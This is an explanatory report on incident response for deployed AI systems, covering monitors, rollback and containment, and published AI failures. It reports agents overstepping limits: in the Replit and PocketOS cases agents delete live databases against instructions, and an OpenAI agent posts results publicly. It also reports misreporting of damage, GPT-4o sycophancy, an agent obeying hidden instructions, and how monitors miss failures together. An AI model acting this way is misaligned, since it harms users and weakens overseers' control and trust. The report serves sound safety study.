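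Human approval works better for agents than for chat. But suppose the retailer adds an agent that proposes 400 refunds a day. If each takes a minute to check, staff will spend nearly seven hours a day on them and will probably stop reading carefully. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to deny unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for approval. The retailer could similarly ask staff to check only refunds above £100.

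Disabling the refund tool would leave the agent able to answer questions, but it might stop the agent after it has cancelled an order but before it has refunded the customer. The playbook therefore needs a step to find cancelled orders that still need refunds.

A rate limit puts a ceiling on the loss:

largest loss = actions allowed per hour × largest value of each × hours until someone stops them

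If a retailer's AI agent can issue at most ten refunds an hour of up to £50 each, and nobody notices a fault for three hours, the retailer can lose at most £1,500. At 400 refunds an hour, it could lose £60,000. The hourly limit is most useful if it is in place before the fault begins.

A fallback model helps only if the original model caused the failure. If the search index is outdated, for example, any model that reads it could give the same wrong answer. The team also needs to test the fallback in advance, because it may have faults they don't know about.

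Rollback works well when a recent change caused the fault. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change on 9 July 2025. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had high error rates for about 35 minutes. OpenAI rolled back the change to restore normal service. A dashboard could count the errors from that fault, but when a change causes wrong answers, a team has to ask test questions after the rollback to find out whether it worked.

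How to contain a failure also depends on the type of system. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting the memory of an assistant that remembers past conversations, quarantining the data source of a system that searches documents, and disabling an agent's tools.

### What survives a rollback

Rolling back an AI system changes its future behaviour but doesn't reverse actions an agent has already taken, such as changing database records, transferring money or sending emails.

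In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding service. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the episode in public posts, and The Register and other outlets reported it.

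Returning to an earlier version of the agent would have left the database empty, so Lemkin needed to restore the data from Replit's stored copies. The agent's replies wrongly described this as impossible, but Lemkin tried it and it worked. A team in this position should check the backups itself, because a malfunctioning agent is a poor source of advice about the damage.

The freeze also failed to contain the agent, because it was only an instruction in a conversation and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, even if it ignores its instructions.

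Restoring a backup can reverse a deletion, but it doesn't recover anything recorded after the backup was made. If a shop backs up its database overnight, takes 40 orders an hour from 9:00 and loses the database at 16:00, it has to reconstruct 280 orders. Payments are harder to reverse because the money is in someone else's account, and the recipient may already have spent it.

Messages are the hardest to contain, because deleting them doesn't erase what recipients have already learned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that posted its solution to a programming contest on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to share results only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

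Building in a delay beforehand is much easier. The retailer could mark records as deleted for 30 days before erasing them, hold refunds for an hour, and queue outgoing emails for ten minutes. Stopping the system within the delay would then also prevent the action.

### Can staff see the fault and isolate it?

In Japan, the AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) proposes judging a system by two properties before anything goes wrong. Observability is how well staff can see what the system is doing and why. Controllability is how well they can limit the harm without stopping more than necessary. Together these give four situations:

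| | Staff can contain the fault | Staff can't contain the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | Ideal: they isolate the affected part and keep the rest running | Limited control: they can see the fault but can't intervene |
| **Staff can't observe it** | Limited observation: they stop too much because they don't know the cause | Unmanaged: they can neither explain the fault nor stop it |

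Suppose an assistant that searches company documents starts revealing personal information. If staff can trace the answers to one file and remove it, everyone else can carry on working. If they can't, they may have to shut down the whole assistant. Lemkin's situation was closer to limited control, since he could watch the agent work but could not enforce the freeze.

The AI Safety Institute illustrates an unmanaged failure with a fictional company whose planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions. The agent orders an unauthorised shipment at night, and the goods leave before staff notice. The developer says its model is working normally, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the cause remains unclear. In the improved version, another AI detects the abnormal command and the system blocks only that shipment.

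The story illustrates the approach but isn't evidence that it works. The improved version assumes that the second AI recognises the bad command and raises no false alarms. A simpler rule requiring a manager's approval for unscheduled shipments would also have prevented the loss. The AI Safety Institute presents the framework as a concept and sets no pass marks, so an organisation has to add its own. It could, for instance, require an engineer to trace any answer to its source document and model version within ten minutes, and then switch off answers on one subject without affecting the others.

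The AI Safety Institute also recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI system fails. Otherwise, a fault in the system could also disable the control used to stop it.

### Automatic and human decisions

Software reacts faster than people but can also stop a healthy system. If the monitor had automatically redirected returns questions to staff on the Monday of the returns fault, about 15 fewer customers would have received the wrong answer. This would have saved about £240, or £16 per customer, because a wrong answer costs £20 and a reply from staff costs £4.

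Suppose a fault like that happens once every three months, the monitor triggers wrongly six times in the same period, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to reverse each mistake. Each mistake sends seven or eight returns questions to staff, at a cost of about £30. The six mistakes therefore cost £180, and the automatic change is only just worth having. If the monitor switched off the whole assistant instead, each mistake would divert 75 conversations and cost £300, for a total of £1,800. The retailer should therefore let software redirect questions on one subject, but leave it to a person to switch off the whole assistant.

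People are too slow to stop some actions, though. An agent can delete a database in a second, so only an automatic block will prevent that. If a mistaken block just delays the task until someone checks it, the organisation can tolerate quite a few.

After finding unwanted behaviour in a model built for long tasks, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review it more closely. The user can resume the work after a false alarm, so a mistaken pause does little harm, but a user who wants the job finished may resume too readily. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

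### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system for stopping research jobs, such as training and evaluating models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system marks the job as stopped and refuses its next request for output. The delay comes from a cache that temporarily stores permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

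The figure does not apply to ChatGPT or to a deployer's assistant. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, internal use and external use separately. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's customer services have their own shutdown arrangements.

The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and requires a pause if staff can't dismiss a possible breach within another 30 minutes. A case that used all the time allowed would take about an hour to stop, of which the 35 seconds would be about 1%. Even an instant stop would not undo the agent's earlier messages and deletions.

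### When the monitor is down

If a monitor stops working, the organisation can let the AI system continue unchecked or stop it until the monitor works again. Engineers call these failing open and failing closed. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, so if it goes down, the models it controls stop producing output. OpenAI similarly advises developers to block an agent's sensitive cybersecurity actions when review is unavailable.

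When a system fails closed, a fault in its monitor also interrupts the service. If the retailer's monitor is down for 0.1% of the assistant's operating hours, about 1,100 conversations a year will go to staff. The retailer might accept that for refunds and safety questions, but let the assistant keep answering questions about opening hours while the monitor is down.

The case for failing open is clearer in medicine. The hospital's X-ray model only changes the order in which radiologists read images. If its drift monitor fails for an afternoon, switching off the model as well would delay urgent patients and prevent very little harm. Whether to fail open depends on what the AI system could do unchecked and what people would do without it, so the owner should decide separately for each function.

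### Ending containment safely

Restarting a system can cause a second incident. In one incident described on OpenAI's status page, a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the software that allocates computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and temporarily removed several parts of the service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

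The retailer's refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the retailer pauses it for three hours while 200 refunds wait in the queue, and staff pay 60 of them by hand after customers complain. If the agent restarts and works through the whole queue, it will pay those 60 customers twice. The playbook should require staff to remove requests already paid before they restart the agent with a low rate limit.

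OpenAI restored its long-running model in stages. It paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and then allowed limited use under continued monitoring. Turning the failures into tests is particularly useful because a general test had missed them.

### Do scripts help?

Surgery provides some of the best evidence that written steps help people in an emergency. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding and cardiac arrest. Each team used checklists in some crises and worked from memory in others. They missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

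The comparison is convincing because the same teams worked under both conditions. It also resembles incident response, because experienced people had to remember rare procedures under pressure. But the researchers chose crises that had checklists and that medicine already knew how to handle. A team facing a new kind of AI failure may have no checklist and no known procedure to follow.

Introducing a checklist in real hospitals doesn't guarantee better results either. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared deaths before and after 101 hospitals introduced checklists. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could have been due to chance. The checklists were for routine operations, not crises, and the study couldn't show how carefully each team used them. An incident playbook probably wouldn't improve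 results either if staff opened it only to satisfy an auditor.

Google's estimate that playbooks make repairs about three times faster is more directly relevant because it concerns software. But Google published no comparison to support it, and teams that write playbooks may also be better trained. The surgical trial is stronger evidence that written steps help. Neither source shows how much time a playbook would save when an AI assistant gives harmful answers.

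### AI agents as responders

AI agents can read logs far faster than engineers can, so organisations would like to use them to diagnose and repair faults. The early results were poor. *OpenRCA* (2025) gave language models the records of 335 failures in three business software systems and asked for details such as which component failed, when and why. The best performer, Claude 3.5 with a purpose-built agent, solved 11% of cases. *ITBench* (2025), from IBM and academic researchers, tested agents on realistic operations tasks. In the first published results, they resolved 13.8% of the scenarios that involved keeping services running.

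Agent design can improve the results. *STRATUS* (2025) divided the work between several specialised agents and undid any repair that left the system in a worse state before trying again. On two sets of test problems, it repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Undoing failed repairs is also valuable because an AI responder with permission to change a live service can itself cause an incident.

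These figures understate what AI can do now, because current models are much more capable. The tests also use failures that are easier to check than a customer assistant's. An agent repairing a server can see whether it recovers, but when an assistant gives plausible wrong answers, the responder needs the correct policy or a reliable grader to tell whether a fix worked. However, containing a fault often doesn't require diagnosing it, and a responder that only has to redirect questions on one subject has an easier job than the agents in these tests.

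OpenAI's 2026 work tested automatic containment more directly by replaying a small set of tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor and other safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI did not publish a catch rate or the number of wrongful pauses, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay. The result supports letting an AI pause another AI's work, but not letting it make repairs without approval.

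The responder's independence also matters for a deployer. If the retailer's assistant and its AI responder run on the same provider's model, one outage can disable both, so the engineer still needs a playbook they can carry out by hand.

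## How the layers depend on one another

The retailer contained its returns fault because the monitor raised an alert, the engineer and the owner acted on it, and the setting that redirected questions worked. If any of these steps had failed, customers would have gone on getting the wrong answer. Detection, decision and containment all have to work, but detection can have backups, because several monitors can watch for the same fault and only one has to catch it.

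### Backups and chains

Suppose a team has two monitors that each catch 80% of failures, and neither is more likely to miss a failure when the other has missed it. Only 4% of failures get past both (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96%.

Real monitors usually share some blind spots. If each of two monitors misses 20% of failures, and half of those are failures that neither can detect, both miss that 10%. Each monitor also misses a ninth of the remaining 90%. If those misses are independent, both monitors miss another 1.1% of all failures, so together they catch about 89%.

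For the chain, the team multiplies the probability that each link holds:

share contained = P(monitors detect it) × P(owner acts on the alert) × P(containment works)

| Case | Detection | Owner acts | Containment works | Failures contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent monitors | 96% | 90% | 85% | 73% |
| Two monitors with shared blind spots | 89% | 90% | 85% | 68% |
| Three independent monitors | 99.2% | 90% | 85% | 76% |
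| Two independent monitors and a more reliable owner | 96% | 99% | 85% | 81% |

Even with perfect monitors, an organisation would contain only 76.5% of failures, because the other two links would fail as often as before. It could strengthen the owner's link by, for example, appointing a deputy. If the owner acts 90% of the time and the deputy acts in 90% of the remaining cases, somebody acts 99% of the time.

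An extra monitor also adds false alarms, which can make the owner less attentive. If her chance of acting falls from 90% to 85% as a result, the team contains 72% of failures with three monitors, slightly fewer than with two. The nurses responded more slowly after many useless alarms, which suggests that this risk is realistic.

### Where the time goes

The chain calculation treats each failure as either contained or not, but the harm also depends on how long containment takes:

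harm ≈ bad answers per hour × hours to (detect + acknowledge + decide + contain)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a faulty service gives 1,000 bad answers an hour. The team takes 72 hours to detect the fault, one hour to acknowledge the alert, four hours to decide what to do and one minute to roll back. About 77,000 bad answers go out, 72,000 of them before anyone notices. Reducing the rollback time from one minute to zero would prevent only about 17 of them.

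If the team cuts detection to one hour, the total falls to about 6,000. The four-hour decision is then the longest delay, so the next improvement should be to the owner's authority or the playbook. The formula assumes a steady rate of bad answers, but if the provider is still releasing a faulty model to more customers each day, later hours do more damage than early ones.

Faults that a team misses or fails to contain can do more harm than all the others combined. Suppose the team contains 73% of faults within five hours, and the others run for two weeks until enough customers complain. If each fault produces 1,000 bad answers an hour, the average fault produces more than 90,000, and about 96% of all bad answers come from the faults that ran for two weeks.

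### Monitors that miss the same failures

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks fail to block the same AI agent actions before they take effect. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language-model graders each missed 10.5% of them, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with about 1.1% expected if the graders were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one grader together missed only 1.3%, close to the prediction for independent checks. Adding the rules to one grader therefore reduced misses more than adding a second grader did, even though the rules missed more on their own.

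Yang also extended the rules, which reduced their misses by a fifth when they were used alone. When combined with three graders, however, the extended rules caught nothing that the old rules and the same graders had missed. A team choosing a new monitor should therefore test it on the failures its existing monitors miss. These results may not hold in other settings, because Yang used prepared cases and the rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in one unfamiliar collection.

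Some checks could also refer an action to a person, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. A referral should count only if somebody reviews it and acts on it, so a monitor's catch rate can depend on the people who receive its referrals.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a standard formula to describe AI systems that check each other's work. For two monitors it becomes:

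P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the misses coincide. For the two monitors with shared blind spots, it adds 7.1 percentage points to the 4% that independence predicts. Ghanem also proposes testing an AI checker by comparing its miss rate on errors made by the system it checks with its miss rate on errors from an independent source. A grader that misses 10% of errors planted by people but 30% of the assistant's own is a poor check on that assistant.

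Using a different supplier doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem points out that two organisations may license the same model, and that models from different companies may share training data or rely on the same documents. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the automated grader's assessment before forming a view. The retailer could avoid this by showing reviewers the customer's question and the answer first, and the grader's comments afterwards.

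Measurements of grader panels suggest that using different suppliers reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatically labelled shopping data, the average correlation between graders' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 grader configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that five graders supplied 90% of the independent information from all nine. Better models may not prevent shared errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

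Backups that tend to fail together can still be valuable. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. On 429 of a million test inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. But taking the majority answer from three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

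Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Monitors can have the same weakness. Two graders from different suppliers may both pass a bad answer if the team gives them the same vague rubric.

### One cause, several layers

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards. Reliability engineers describe the risk with a beta factor, the probability that the cause of one safeguard's failure also disabled its backups. Suppose two paging services are each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor of 10%, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or eleven times as often. Adding a third service with the same weakness would barely reduce that figure.

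A single cause can also break several links of the chain:

| Cause | Detection | Decision | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier of both the assistant and the grader has an outage | The grader stops | The engineer gets no examples to judge | The fallback model, from the same supplier, is down too |
| The company's login system fails | Nobody can open the dashboard | Nobody can look up the owner's number | Nobody can open the settings page |
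| A cloud outage affects the assistant and the alerting software | Alerts don't leave the system | The owner receives no page | The stop control doesn't respond |
| A holiday sale brings heavy traffic | False alerts increase | The owner and deputy are both away | Support staff have no time for redirected questions |

Average reliability figures can hide dependence between layers. A paging service might work 99.9% of the time, but if cloud outages cause half of the assistant's failures and also stop the pages, the team will get no page for half of the incidents. The team has to ask how well each layer works during a failure, when conditions may be much worse than usual.

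To find common causes, the retailer can list the suppliers, networks, logins and people that each link needs, and look for any that appear more than once. It could then send pages through a different cloud company, keep a printed list of phone numbers, and give the engineer a way to stop the assistant without the company login. Removing every shared dependency would be expensive, so the retailer could reasonably start with those that affect the stop control, because staff may need it when everything else has failed.

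### Reason's Swiss cheese model

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) gives the best-known picture of layered defence. It compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or on procedures. These three kinds of defence resemble an AI deployer's monitors, owners and playbooks.

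Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and others, and can lie dormant for years. At Knight Capital, the technician's missing the eighth server was an active failure. The unused Power Peg code and the warning emails that nobody was required to read were latent conditions, and Knight could have found both beforehand.

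*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes the model's history and its critics. Reason drew the first version in 1987 with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who contributed his industry's idea of defence in depth. AI developers now use the same idea, and OpenAI lists it among its core principles (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025).

Nancy Leveson, who worked on the 1986 programming experiment, argues that Reason's model is a new version of a 1930s theory that compared accidents to falling dominoes, and that it assumes the barriers are independent. Sidney Dekker objects that the model encourages people to improve each part of an organisation while neglecting the whole. Other critics say it gives practitioners too little help in finding the holes in a real system.

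Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, rejects the comparison of Reason's model to a row of dominoes. One falling domino knocks over the next, whereas Reason expects the second barrier to hold when the first fails. Hopkins accepts that real barriers are often not fully independent and that when one fails, the rest sometimes fail with it, but he doesn't consider this a fault in the model.

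AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, gives an example of barriers that fail together. Hospitals use several checks to avoid operating on the wrong side of a patient, but a single emergency can defeat three of them. The surgeon may have had no chance to see the patient beforehand, a rushed technician may mislabel the X-ray, and staff may not mark the correct site on the patient's body.

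Reason said that he never intended the Swiss cheese picture as a scientific model that an experiment could refute. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a shared image for people with different expertise. However, a survey of health professionals, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005), suggests that people agree less about its meaning than they think. Larouzee and Le Coze report that all the respondents said they were comfortable with the model, but only half knew that the arrow through the holes led to the risk of an accident.

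The Swiss cheese picture can also mislead an AI deployer about its own response. In the picture, one intact slice stops the hazard, but a perfect playbook can't stop a failure that nobody has detected. The monitors, the owner and the playbook therefore form a single slice. A second slice would have to limit harm without them, as a cap on an agent's refunds does. If such a safeguard stopped half of the failures that get past the chain that stops 73%, the total would rise to 87%, more than the chain achieves with the more reliable owner.

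### Changing thresholds and playbooks after an incident

After an incident, reviewers can work out how long each step took and what would have shortened it. On the Monday of the returns fault, the retailer took an hour to detect the problem, 15 minutes to check and escalate it, and 15 minutes to contain it.

The grader could check the same number of answers in smaller batches, 25 every 15 minutes instead of 100 every hour, and raise an alert at three contradictions. This would have given the retailer a slightly better than even chance of an alert at 9:15. But if the grader marks 1.5% of answers as contradictions on a normal day, false alerts would rise from about one every three or four weeks to nearly two a week. The new monitor of the index's age is a better remedy for this fault.

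The playbook could also be changed so that the engineer redirects returns questions as soon as the fault is confirmed and then phones the owner. The engineer phoned the owner first, and about seven customers got the wrong answer in the 15 minutes between the call and the redirection.

Fixing one index would leave the same weakness elsewhere. Reason says that organisations that do dangerous work with unusually few accidents, such as air traffic control centres, generalise from a failure and look for reforms to the whole system. The retailer should therefore check every other program that refreshes data overnight and could fail without an error message.

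Organisations can learn the same lessons from near misses, without the harm. If an engineer happens to notice an outdated index at 8:50 and repairs it, no customer suffers, but the retailer has learned that it needs a monitor. Sidhu and colleagues report that established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

The team also needs to check whether its changes worked. Pan and colleagues recommend treating a stricter rule or a retrained model as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it. The comparison has to account for usage, since ten failures in two million answers is twice the rate of ten in four million.

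Pan and colleagues illustrate this with Californian tests of self-driving cars from December 2017 to November 2019. The number of times the cars left autonomous mode per mile driven fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but that trend could have been chance once they allowed for the uneven variation in the data. A retailer with one serious incident every three months has far less data and might wait years for a clear result. It can learn sooner by tracking near misses and how long each step of the response takes.

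Changes made after incidents can cause new problems if they only ever add alerts and instructions. Reason counts untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures among the latent conditions that lead to accidents. If the retailer tries checking every 15 minutes and finds that the index monitor catches the same faults earlier, it should return to hourly checks.

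## What each layer did in published failures

The retailer that contained its fault half an hour after the alert is an invented example. For real failures, the best evidence comes from the reviews, with dates, that some companies publish afterwards. Anthropic has published such reviews of two series of failures, and OpenAI of one. In a fourth case, both the company that lost its data and the supplier that hosted the data have published accounts. Together, these sources give a fair idea of when each failure began, what gave the first signal, who decided what to do, what contained the failure and how long each step took.

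### Three bugs in Claude's serving layer

In August 2025 three separate faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. All three were in the serving layer, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much worse, and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Some users were affected far more than others, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

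The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. It also put obvious syntax errors into code.

The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable next token sometimes vanished from the model's options and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they deployed what they thought was a proper repair and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

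Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September, after 8 days. It corrected the routing on 4 September, after 30 days, but the correction did not reach all of its own services until 16 September. Also on 4 September, it rolled back the third fault for the model Haiku 3.5, after about 10 days, but the fault affected an older model, Opus 3, until 12 September.

### Why nobody saw them sooner

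Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, more than halfway through the 30 days the routing fault lasted.

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give the right final answer. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions had run through the live service while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers. Even if the model had failed all eight misrouted questions, its score would have dropped by less than one percentage point. A score of about 80% typically varies by more than that by chance from one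 set of 1,000 questions to another.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers people were complaining about online. The limits are worth having, but they make the feedback button much more important, because it gives engineers a conversation they can try to reproduce.

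The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't connect the two because the change looked routine. The third fault was especially hard to diagnose because it came and went with factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there anyway. This was sensible containment, since the rollback had little downside and finding the cause could wait.

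Anthropic's public notices lagged behind its engineering work. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, reported two bugs and described both as resolved. It did not mention the corrupted output, whose cause Anthropic had rolled back a week earlier. Three days later, the company added that one of the two bugs had also affected Opus 3. Until then, a deployer using Opus 3 would have had little reason to check the model's answers.

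Faults that produce error codes get a much quicker response. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records that on 27 November 2026 the company announced at 10:34 that requests to Claude Fable 5.2 were failing unusually often, and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix. The fault must have started some time before the first notice, but the response took minutes, compared with weeks for the silent faults.

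### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes Anthropic made on purpose, one of which contained a bug.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April, after 34 days, it restored high effort. Detection was quick, and most of the delay came from the decision to reverse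 the change, because Anthropic had chosen the trade-off knowingly and needed a good deal of feedback to change its mind.

On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to make sessions that had been idle for more than an hour cheaper to resume. Claude Code usually keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. The change was supposed to delete the old reasoning from these idle sessions once, but a bug caused the program to delete it on every later turn as well. The model carried on with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the change.

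The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Like the invented pharmacy's fifty-word limit, it did more damage than expected. Anthropic had tested the wording for several weeks and found no decline. While investigating the complaints, it ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

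Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the reported problems. Many staff were using a version meant for trying out new features, which differed from the public one. The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and typical automated tests never sit idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

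Some users separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic believes this happened because each deletion forced the service to process text that it would otherwise have stored from the previous turn. A simple count of how often resumed sessions reprocessed old text might have revealed the bug sooner than any test of answer quality.

### Did the 2025 remedies help?

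After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems, and better tools for investigating users' feedback without compromising their privacy. Seven months later, users again gave the first signal, and Anthropic again had trouble telling their complaints from normal variation. The first correction came about a month after the investigation began, no faster than in 2025.

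The promises may still have done some good. In 2026 Anthropic could confirm immediately that its serving layer, where all the 2025 faults had been, was healthy. The new checks may have made this possible, although Anthropic doesn't credit them. They may also have caught other faults before they reached users, which nobody outside the company would know about.

The 2026 failures came from the product built around the model. Testing the model's answers to a fresh question would miss a fault there that appears only after an hour's pause. To address this, Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of tests on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and give any change that might make the model less capable a trial period and a gradual release.

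Both sets of promises fit the failures that prompted them rather closely. Reason advises generalising from a failure, which here could mean a broader check, such as repeatedly running long, realistic sessions with interruptions through the public product. This might catch a fault in the model, the serving layer or the program around them, but it would be expensive and would still sample only a small part of what users do.

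### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank in describing a warning that the company received before the launch and overruled.

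OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less so. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

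Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

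OpenAI then chose to rely on favourable numbers from users over vague doubts from a few experts, which it later called the wrong decision. Like the retailer's customer ratings, the A/B test was poor at detecting this fault, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt edit was useful containment because it was in place during the rollback. Neither step could help people who had already acted on bad advice, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,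 a shorter review from the same week.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and announce even subtle updates. Its earlier safety checks could already block a launch, but they focused on misuse by malicious users. The change to the rule for blocking launches matters most here, because an additional test would have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the launch over it.

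### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent it used, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation, deleting the database and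 its backups within nine seconds.

No monitor or person could have intervened in that time. The agent's written instructions did not stop it either, though they prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of any action after the fact.

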